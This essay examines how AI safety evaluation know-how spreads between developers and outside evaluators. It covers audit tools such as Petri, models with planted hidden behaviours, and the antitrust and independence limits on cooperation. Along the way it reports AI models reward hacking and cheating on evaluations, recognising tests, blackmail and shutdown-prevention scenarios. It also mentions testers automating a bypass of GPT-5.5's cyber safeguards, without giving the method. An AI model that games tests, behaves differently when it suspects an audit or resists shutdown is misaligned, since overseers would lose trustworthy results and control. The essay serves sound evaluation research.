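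Judges make mistakes too. Souly and colleagues read a sample of the transcripts that the grader had flagged in UK AISI's tests for sabotage of safety research, and all of them were false alarms. Gupta and colleagues repeatedly corrected Bloom's judge after finding its errors in transcripts. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge, its ranking of 40 transcripts had a correlation of 0.86 with their ranking by hand, where 1 would mean the same order. Anyone who downloads Bloom gets the improved judge, and so some of the benefit of that reading, without having to repeat it.

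### How the tools have spread

UK AISI used a pre-release version of Petri to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside researchers have since used Petri in an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also mentions Gram, a similar framework that the Google DeepMind researchers David Lindner, Victoria Krakovna and Sebastian Farquhar built for testing Gemini agents. So the approach reached a direct competitor within about seven months of publication, and no staff exchange appears to have been necessary. By May 2026 Anthropic had handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation non-profit, so that the rest of the industry would regard Petri's results as neutral.

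Souly and colleagues at UK AISI found that the basic version often produced unconvincing audits, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake output. To simulate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they intercepted the requests it sends to Anthropic's servers and used them to rebuild its tools and instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the resulting audits as less test-like than the basic ones 74% of the time. The institute has a close relationship with Anthropic, but it got these details by watching software that any customer can run. Later users don't have to repeat this work, because an add-on that draws on it, Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, runs the target inside the real Claude Code, Codex or Google's equivalent, Gemini CLI.

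Know-how has also passed in the other direction. According to The Decoder, Anthropic built Petri on Inspect, UK AISI's open framework for testing models. METR moved its tests from Vivaria to Inspect and re-evaluated its models so that nobody would mistake the effects of the new software for changes in the models. Teams that share a framework can run each other's tests without a visit, but they can't learn from the framework what to test.

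### Practice on models with known faults

Outsiders can also practise on models with deliberately planted faults. In March 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective to study how well auditors could find that objective. It released an open replication that December, and in early 2026 it added *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours.

The collection also gives a realistic idea of how an audit combines tools. In one set-up, Petri runs 106 standard scenarios three times on each model, which yields about 318 transcripts per model. An AI investigator then gets summaries of the 50 that look most worrying or bizarre and can open any of them in full.

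Models with planted faults come closer to replacing a teacher than any manual does, because a team anywhere can practise on them and find out whether it was right. But the team knows there is a fault to find. Evaluators of a real model have to decide when to stop looking, and they may never learn whether they stopped too early.

### OpenAI's guidance for evaluators

In guidance published in May 2026, OpenAI advised outside evaluators to choose a harness according to the claim they want to support. To measure a model's best performance, they should use the strongest set-up that a capable user would use. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test whether safeguards hold, they should mount the strongest credible attack. OpenAI also lists five things that can spoil a result: reward hacking, refusals, answers the model saw in training or can look up, broken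 tasks, and deliberate underperformance.

Readers can follow some of this advice without further help. When UK AISI raised the budget in its cyberattack tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget. A score is therefore only a lower bound until more budget stops helping. Applying that lesson takes money more than skill. OpenAI also suggests reporting the cost of each success. If a model succeeds once in 50 attempts at $20 each, an attacker would pay only about $1,000 per success, which is more worrying than the 2% success rate suggests.

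Other advice depends heavily on who applies it. The rule to discard successes achieved by cheating is easy to write down, but recognising them is hard. Human reviewers identified some of GPT-5.4's successes as cheating, which cut METR's estimate of the length of tasks it could complete from about 13 hours to about 6. The effect can be much larger with newer models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

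The table sets some of OpenAI's advice beside the decisions that it appears to leave open.

| OpenAI's advice | What the evaluator still has to decide |
|---|---|
| Use the strongest credible harness | Which harness that is for a new model, and when to stop improving it |
| Compare models under the same conditions | Whether the shared harness handicaps one of them |
| Discard successes that come from reward hacking | Which shortcuts count as cheating |
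| Report signs that the model recognised the test | How far those signs weaken a good result |

OpenAI gives evaluators specific written advice on drawing out a model's strongest performance, but it has not made this advice public. Access to it is therefore one benefit of a relationship with OpenAI.

OpenAI says it left misalignment tests unresolved because a harness that lets a model work for longer may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour to look for. Evaluators who try hard enough to provoke misbehaviour may also create it themselves, whereas those testing an ability want the model's best honest result and can keep trying harder as long as they rule out cheating. Lindner and colleagues, using Gram, found that measured sabotage fell almost to zero with more realistic environments and fewer nudges. Evaluators have to judge how much nudging is fair, and OpenAI offers no rule for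 that.

### What insiders have and outsiders lack

Outsiders may build poor tests because they lack skill or material. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured the effect of supplying material. Petri's auditor normally invents everything the target sees, but they gave it a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. A judge model then compared pairs of transcripts, one from an audit for reward hacking and one from real use of Claude Code, and chose the more realistic one. If audits were indistinguishable from real use, the judge would choose the audit about half the time.

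The judge chose the audit in 4.6% of pairs without the library and in 32.8% with it. That closes about three fifths of the gap to 50%, and the whole gain came from files. This fits the economists' view that much supposedly tacit knowledge is merely unwritten or unshared. Anthropic has since added the feature to Petri.

The library of insiders' files helped less elsewhere. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the figure stayed near zero. Rewriting the seed to make it more detailed and plausible raised the figure to 15.0%, and then adding the library raised it only to 19.3%. Writing a better seed takes skill, and here it helped more than the library did. In tests of sycophancy in ordinary chats, examples of real users' messages made no substantial difference.

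Developers have records of real conversations, which outsiders cannot easily reconstruct. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe work at OpenAI that tested new models on the opening parts of such conversations, with identifying details removed. The models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they do in real use. A visitor could probably learn this method in a day but would have to leave the conversations behind.

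Kissane and colleagues used small samples. Their Claude Code transcripts were 25 sessions of the first author's own work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge. Some newer models are harder to fool. When Ahlqvist and colleagues ran models inside real coding harnesses and asked each model to judge its own audits, the rate rose from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.8. With a model that detects audits as well as Opus 4.8 does, an auditor gains hardly anything from having the real harness instead of an imitation.

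The effect of realistic material on the results is also uncertain. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. But when Slater and colleagues gave the auditor a real codebase, the average reward-hacking score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing of auditor and target, and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The targets may have behaved better because the work looked real, or the codebase may have led the auditor to try a narrower range of scenarios. An outsider who followed the instructions correctly would still not know which of these had happened.

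### When the reader is an AI agent

The laser builders failed partly because the papers left out details that the builders did not think to vary. AI agents can read every paper on a subject and try hundreds of variations, so they might recover such details without asking anyone.

Some results from 2026 support this. In April Anthropic reported that its agents had outperformed human researchers on weak-to-strong generalisation, the line of research that Jan Leike brought from OpenAI. In March it had published A3, an agent that fixes a model's safety failures through fine-tuning, with minimal human intervention. The other channels pass on very little training know-how, so a tool that contained even part of it would be valuable to outsiders.

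Agents can also learn from very short documents. Slater and colleagues gave Petri's auditor transcripts of the target's past behaviour on a benchmark for reward hacking, and the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark. The scores rose in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase remained when they supplied the abstract alone. The auditor had apparently learned more from the abstract about how to tempt a model into cheating. The benefit did not carry over when they described the same behaviour in different terms.

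In another case, UK AISI's experts found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, then used the coding agent Codex to build a harness that applied the method automatically throughout long tasks.

Ahlqvist and colleagues found a subtler failure when they asked models to criticise an auditor's messages so that the audits would look more realistic. GPT-5.5's suggestions made the audits more realistic, but only about 9% of its critiques took the purpose of the test into account, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8. Many audits drifted from what they were supposed to test. The researchers noticed because they had also measured how closely each audit followed its seed.

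Agents reduce the need for contact most on tasks where they can check their own success, such as rebuilding a harness or trying to reproduce a published number. They reduce it much less in tests for misbehaviour, because running an unconvincing scenario a thousand times would not reveal that it is unconvincing.

### Measuring what contact adds

Most of this evidence is about what documents and tools can do. Finding out what contact adds to them would take an experiment, which could be fairly simple, but no developer or institute appears to have published one.

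Suppose that a team at a developer and a team at a safety institute each read the same 100 transcripts and flag those that show deception. Each flags 25. Working separately from a written rubric, they give the same verdict on 74. Two teams that flagged a quarter of the transcripts at random would also agree on many of them, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. By chance, both teams would flag a given transcript with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 and both would pass it with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, so p_e is 0.625. Kappa is (0.74 − 0.625) / 0.375, or about 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

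The teams then spend a week reviewing disputed transcripts together. Afterwards, each team flags 25 of 100 new transcripts, and their decisions match on 90, which gives a kappa of about 0.73.

The meeting may not account for the whole improvement, because the teams also had a week's practice and probably cleared up ambiguities that a better rubric would have settled. The experiment therefore needs a control group of other pairs of teams that practise for the same week without meeting, using a rubric with definitions, worked examples and annotated transcripts. Suppose they end up agreeing on 86.

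| | Original rubric | Better documents, no meeting | Joint review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams flag | 12 | 18 | 20 |
| Only one team flags | 26 | 14 | 10 |
| Neither team flags | 62 | 68 | 70 |
| κ | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

In this invented case, practice and better documents account for about three quarters of the improvement, and contact adds only about 0.1. Slater and colleagues would have made a similar mistake if they had not tested the abstract alone, because they would have credited the transcripts with most of the abstract's effect.

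A difference of 0.1 could easily be due to chance with so few transcripts. By the usual approximation, each group would need to read more than 500 to distinguish it from chance. The experiment would also need several pairs of teams per group, since some people work better together. When misbehaviour is rare, kappa can be low even if the teams agree on almost every transcript. If each team flags 2 transcripts out of 100 and they have one in common, they agree on 98, but kappa is only about 0.49.

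Slater and colleagues used three AI judges, each from a different developer, and how well the judges agreed gives a rough idea of what written instructions alone can achieve. Their agreement on the target's behaviour ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle graded scores and more than two judges. These figures are not directly comparable with kappa for yes-or-no verdicts, and people might not agree with the models even where the models agree with each other.

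Teams can also reach agreement by adopting the same mistake, which is a danger if the institute's staff defer to the developer's. Some transcripts should therefore come from models with planted faults, so that each team's answers can be checked against a known correct answer as well as the other team's. The researchers should also test both groups again a few months later, on a new model and without help.

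## Secrecy, competition law and independence as limits on contact

In such an experiment, a developer's staff would spend a week showing outsiders real transcripts and explaining how they judge them. A rival could use some of what it learned to build a better product, and lawyers might object to two competitors talking so freely. If the contact does go ahead, evaluators may be lenient with a host they depend on, and teams that learn from each other may come to overlook the same faults.

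### Alignment know-how also builds better products

Much of what alignment researchers know would help a competitor make stronger models. A harness that draws out a model's most dangerous hacking ability will often also get more useful work out of it. The same is true of knowledge about training. Kutasov and colleagues cut Claude's blackmail rate by adding reasoning about values to the training examples. A company that understood why this worked could try similar examples to make a model more persistent or better at following a customer's instructions.

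Other know-how has little commercial value. Few customers will choose a model because its developer knows that graders misread polite refusals, so in von Hippel's terms the developer loses almost nothing by sharing this. But practitioners can't easily separate this kind of know-how from the commercially valuable kind in conversation. An engineer who explains why a low blackmail score is misleading will probably have to describe the training data behind it.

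### The 2025 access dispute

Anthropic and OpenAI had a dispute over a similar overlap in summer 2025, shortly before they published their tests of each other's models. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's staff using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to help test GPT-5, and announced on 1 August that it had cut off their API access. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its service to build a competing product, according to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. An Anthropic spokesperson called OpenAI's use "a direct violation of our terms of service".

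The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with its own models at coding, writing and safety. OpenAI called this "industry standard" and said Anthropic's decision to cut off its access was disappointing. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so the companies did not disagree about whether rivals should test each other's models for safety.

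Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether OpenAI used Claude only to measure GPT-5 or also to improve it. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, since a developer that learns exactly where a rival's model writes better code also learns what to work on next. Anthropic's exception depends on the purpose of a request, which the company receiving it usually can't see. A future agreement could name the permitted tests, accounts and staff in advance. That would make cheating easier to spot, but it would also discourage testers from following up odd results they hadn't planned to look for.

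### Distillation and the problem of large tests

Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, has made developers more wary of anyone who queries their models on a large scale. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed evidence in 2026 that Chinese companies were distilling their models on an industrial scale and using deception to get access. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, said that Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3.

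It is hard to tell how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut that lead to 4 to 6 months. The Forum's members sell American models, so they have an interest in blaming distillation. According to Just Security, UK AISI found that models anyone can download trailed closed ones in cyber abilities by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. That comparison does not show how much distillation contributed to the change.

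To the host, a large evaluation looks much like distillation, because in both cases someone sends a model thousands of systematically varied prompts and saves the answers. The amount of data can also be similar. Anthropic's agents generated thousands of interactions with OpenAI's models in 2025, and Kutasov and colleagues changed Claude's behaviour with datasets of roughly that size. A dishonest tester could therefore collect enough data during an evaluation for some useful training.

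Reasoning traces make the conflict worse because they are what evaluators most need when looking for deception, and they are also especially valuable to a competitor. A model trained on them can learn how the stronger model works through a problem as well as what it answers.

### Limiting what testers can take away

A developer can reduce these risks without refusing access, but each precaution also removes something that testers learn from.

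The simplest way to protect the host's secrets is to limit what outside evaluators receive. The host can return only the model's final answers, or run the outsiders' tests itself and return only the scores. Scores reveal little about how the host trained its model. However, OpenAI found its grader's mistakes in 2025 by reading Claude's answers, and with scores alone it would probably have published a misleading ranking.

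The two sides can also agree to retain no data. The host deletes the prompts so that it cannot train its model to pass the test, and the testers delete the outputs so that they cannot train a model on them. Some know-how remains, because people remember what they learned from reading the transcripts. But neither side can easily check that the other has deleted everything, and nobody can go back to the transcripts if the result later looks wrong.

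A neutral third party, such as UK AISI or METR, can read both companies' traces and report privately to each. This keeps the rivals from seeing each other's outputs, but it also means their staff never meet. Collins found that go-betweens helped laser builders only if the go-betweens had built a laser themselves. An evaluator who has never trained a frontier model can probably pass on a good deal about testing but much less about training.

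These methods would work better together. A third party could hold the transcripts, invite a few people from each company to read a selection on its premises, and let them take home only notes on method. The readers would hear how their counterparts judge the transcripts, without either company obtaining a set it could train on.

### When competition law allows rivals to cooperate

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever the motive, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

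Safety in itself counts for little in this weighing. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for a professional rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that the decision may rule out using safety benefits to offset a loss of competition.

Most exchanges of alignment know-how shouldn't need such a defence because they don't restrain anything. Two developers that compare their graders' mistakes remain free to train, price and release their models as they like. The risk grows when the companies learn each other's commercial plans or agree to limit what they do. The ratings below are rough judgments because how the law applies depends heavily on the details of each case.

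| Contact between rivals | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing graders' mistakes | Low | Both companies still decide alone what to sell |
| Testing each other's released models | Low | Customers can already use the models |
| Testing each other's unreleased models | Moderate | Testers learn about abilities and likely launch dates |
| Lending staff to each other | Moderate | Visitors may see product plans, and a promise not to hire them limits competition for workers |
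| Agreeing on tests that every model must pass | Moderate | Large companies could design them to keep out small ones |
| Agreeing to delay releases or slow development | High | It resembles an agreement to limit output |

Companies can lower the moderate risks by choosing visitors who have no say over products or prices, agreeing on topics in advance, and having a lawyer attend. The 2025 exchange avoided most of these risks because it covered only released models.

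### How much the law deters

A Just Security article arguing for new legislation calls fear of antitrust law "a central factor" in deterring AI developers from working together on these risks. Its evidence is mostly what developers have told governments and what their employees say off the record about their companies' lawyers. People who had helped develop the proposal wrote the article. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) is more cautious, warning that the risk of scrutiny "may deter" joint safety testing and information sharing even when they are clearly beneficial.

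The 2025 mutual evaluation counts against the stronger claim, since two direct competitors ran it without an exemption. They did so only months after the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made the law less clear in 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. For 24 years, the guidelines had explained how the agencies assessed such cooperation and set out some "safety zones", according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The agencies have since asked the public what should replace them. But one successful project can't show how many others lawyers stopped. As the International Center for Law & Economics points out, legal uncertainty does harm mainly by preventing collaborations.

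A company can ask the Department of Justice or the FTC for an antitrust opinion on a planned project, but this often takes months. A separate law offers some protection to companies that notify the government of joint research, though Just Security considers it generally unavailable for informal cooperation without a contract. Antitrust caution may therefore do the most harm to the informal contact that worked so well elsewhere, as when steel engineers simply phoned someone at another mill. A large joint evaluation can justify weeks of legal review, but a researcher with a quick question about an odd transcript won't go through that.

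### The September 2026 talks

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow down the most advanced AI work. He wanted the US government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them. He wrote that the government did not need to take part, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that there was no need to wait for an exemption or a new law.

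On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He saw no need for an antitrust waiver and compared the work to safety cooperation between airlines.

The two companies' positions conflict less than they first appear to. Amodei hoped that developers would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of AI progress, and agreements to limit progress are the kind most likely to break the law. Lehane was speaking about safety cooperation in general. Lehane's view seems sounder for exchanges of testing know-how, and some specialists agree. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can legally do more joint safety work than the debate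 over a waiver suggests. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption even for a coordinated slowdown, though many wanted official guidance.

Lehane did not say what the three companies' staff had done together. They may have compared methods for finding deception or only discussed policy. The talks are therefore evidence that rivals are willing to meet, but very weak evidence that they shared know-how.

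Three days after Lehane spoke, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the alleged slowdown agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are false.

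Nothing in these accounts suggests that the plaintiffs object to sharing tests or lending staff. But a company lawyer could easily conclude from the suit that it is dangerous to ask publicly whether something is legal. Cautious developers may then say less about joint work, even when it is lawful, which would make it harder for outsiders to learn whether the work passes on any skill.

The government has been unsympathetic to the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. In October, the Trump administration described the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere,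 a smaller AI company, called the plan "a cartel by another name". Gomez competes with these companies, but his worry is reasonable, because if only the three leaders exchange know-how, smaller developers fall further behind in safety as well as in business. The leaders could address much of this concern by publishing whatever know-how they manage to write down.

### What the Banks–Schiff exemption would cover

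In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to exempt some cooperation on AI risks from competition law. Senator Banks's office (2026) presents it as a way for companies to share threat information and coordinate their defences, especially against China. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026) also mentions joint testing and safeguards.

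The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) is broader than its sponsors' emphasis on threats suggests. It would let companies exchange "information or assistance", including software, data and personnel, to identify, test for, investigate or mitigate six kinds of risk. One of these is that an AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, control or shut it down, including through deception. This describes much of what alignment researchers study, although the text does not use the word "alignment".

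The table applies this wording to some likely exchanges. It is an interpretation that no court has tested.

| Exchange between developers | Would the exemption cover it? |
|---|---|
| Signs that a Chinese company is distilling a model | Yes, if the threat to national security is significant |
| Scenarios and graders for detecting sabotage of oversight | Yes |
| Training data that stops a model from resisting shutdown | Probably, if the recipient uses it only for that |
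| A specialist on loan for a month to help with such tests | Probably |
| Ways to reduce sycophancy or needless refusals | Mostly not |
| A training method that also makes the product better | Doubtful |

Exchanges outside the exemption would not become illegal. They would stay under the ordinary rules, which already allow many of them.

The last row matters most for alignment know-how. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk, and no more than an insubstantial part of the action could serve any other aim. A recipient would also need internal controls to limit other uses. A company can restrict access to a file of attack prompts, but not to a researcher's improved sense of which training examples work, and that researcher may be designing a commercial product the following week. The exemption would therefore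 protect know-how already turned into documents or software better than know-how that only contact can pass on.

The bill would also cover agreements to delay or limit AI development if the companies notify the Department of Justice first. This part attracts the most opposition, and sharing know-how does not require it. A version without it might pass more easily.

An earlier law followed the same pattern. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC stated that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Companies remained uncertain, partly because official guidance does not bind private plaintiffs. Congress passed an exemption 20 months after the statement. According to Just Security, the exemption may have changed little about what was legal, but it made the law much clearer.

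It isn't clear whether the AI exemption will become law. Claims Journal, citing one unnamed person, reported in September that Congress had added the exemption bill to the annual defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

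### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The leading developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about flaws in models or their safeguards, threats to them, and model abilities that could endanger the public.

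The announced subjects are mostly facts about models and attackers. A member that reports a new jailbreak helps the others block it, much as UK AISI helped OpenAI by reporting weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. The others learn more if the report explains what led the finder to it, but the announced subjects do not include training methods or the judgment involved in reading a transcript.

Members have been cautious even about discussing distillation, where they all have the same interest. Meserole testified that they had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" when discussing how to identify it, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. Meserole represents companies that might benefit from an exemption. Still, if members hesitate to discuss distillation, they are unlikely to discuss how they train their models. The Forum also does not include SpaceXAI or any start-up,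 so what its members learn from each other does not reach the whole field.

### Evaluators who depend on their hosts

Evaluators who need a developer's permission to come back have a reason to judge it gently, even if the developer never threatens them. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations affected its joint exercise with four companies, and UK AISI lost its early access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic did not submit the model. Payment and the prospect of a job add to the pressure. A secondee may hope the host will hire them later, and the secondee's current employer may not want to upset a useful partner.

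Working inside a company could make this worse. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic now gives METR employee-like access, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same for outside evaluators. Someone who works beside a team for months will understand its reasoning better, and will probably find it harder to call that reasoning careless.

Keeping evaluators at a distance also limits what they can learn. UK AISI could not explain Mythos 5's behaviour without information about its training, and Anthropic reported that sustained contact helped outside testers find more complex flaws. Even a fully independent evaluator may underestimate a model if they know nothing about the developer's harness.

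No study appears to have measured how lenient AI evaluators are, but there is good evidence from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. The auditors' reports became much more truthful, and the plants cut their pollution.

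AI companies could adopt parts of this without giving up the benefits of contact. A fund could pay the evaluators, an outside body could assign them to companies, and a second team could recheck some of their work. The developer's engineers would still explain their systems to the evaluators. However, the companies have promised the White House that they will hire their own auditors. Rechecking is also harder than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same chimney. A second team evaluating alignment would need the same inside access as the first, and few people are qualified to do the work.

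Evaluators that depend on a developer can still criticise it, and doing so need not end the relationship. METR began its longest stay at Anthropic three months after publicly criticising the company's risk report. This is only one case, however, and other developers might react differently.

### When everyone learns the same mistake

Contact can also spread one organisation's blind spots. UK AISI and other evaluators have adopted Petri from Anthropic, so if its standard scenarios omit a kind of misbehaviour, many teams may fail to test for it. Similarly, a secondee who spends months with a team that trusts reasoning traces may bring that assumption back to their own organisation.

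In summer 2026 several of the best-informed organisations turned out to have relied on similar arrangements for containing AI agents. Contact between them may have contributed, but each could have made such an obvious mistake on its own.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that two evaluators examine a model with a serious fault, and each has a probability *m* of missing it. If ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the probability that both miss the fault is:

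P = m² + ρm(1 − m)

The figures below are invented. In the last row, contact has made each evaluator twice as good but also made their mistakes more alike.

| | Each misses (*m*) | Correlation (ρ) | Both miss (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact, unrelated mistakes | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| No contact, similar backgrounds | 20% | 0.3 | 8.8% |
| After contact | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |

After contact, the pair does slightly worse than two evaluators whose mistakes are unrelated, although each of them has improved. But the second row is probably the fairer comparison, because evaluators of AI models read the same papers and use many of the same tools. In that comparison, contact helps. It helps even more when only one outside team examines a model, because the chance of missing the fault falls from 20% to 10% whatever the correlation.

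Outside evaluators have already caught incidents with Claude that Anthropic's own tests missed. Teams can keep this benefit by testing separately and writing down their conclusions before they compare notes. UK AISI and Anthropic gave up some of it by discussing Mythos 5 as they worked, though they probably learned more that way.

Teams can also use graders from several developers, as Slater and colleagues did. Most importantly, they should keep their own tests when they add a partner's. OpenAI gained by learning that Anthropic tests models in long spiritual conversations, but it would have gained much less if it had then dropped its own scheming tests.
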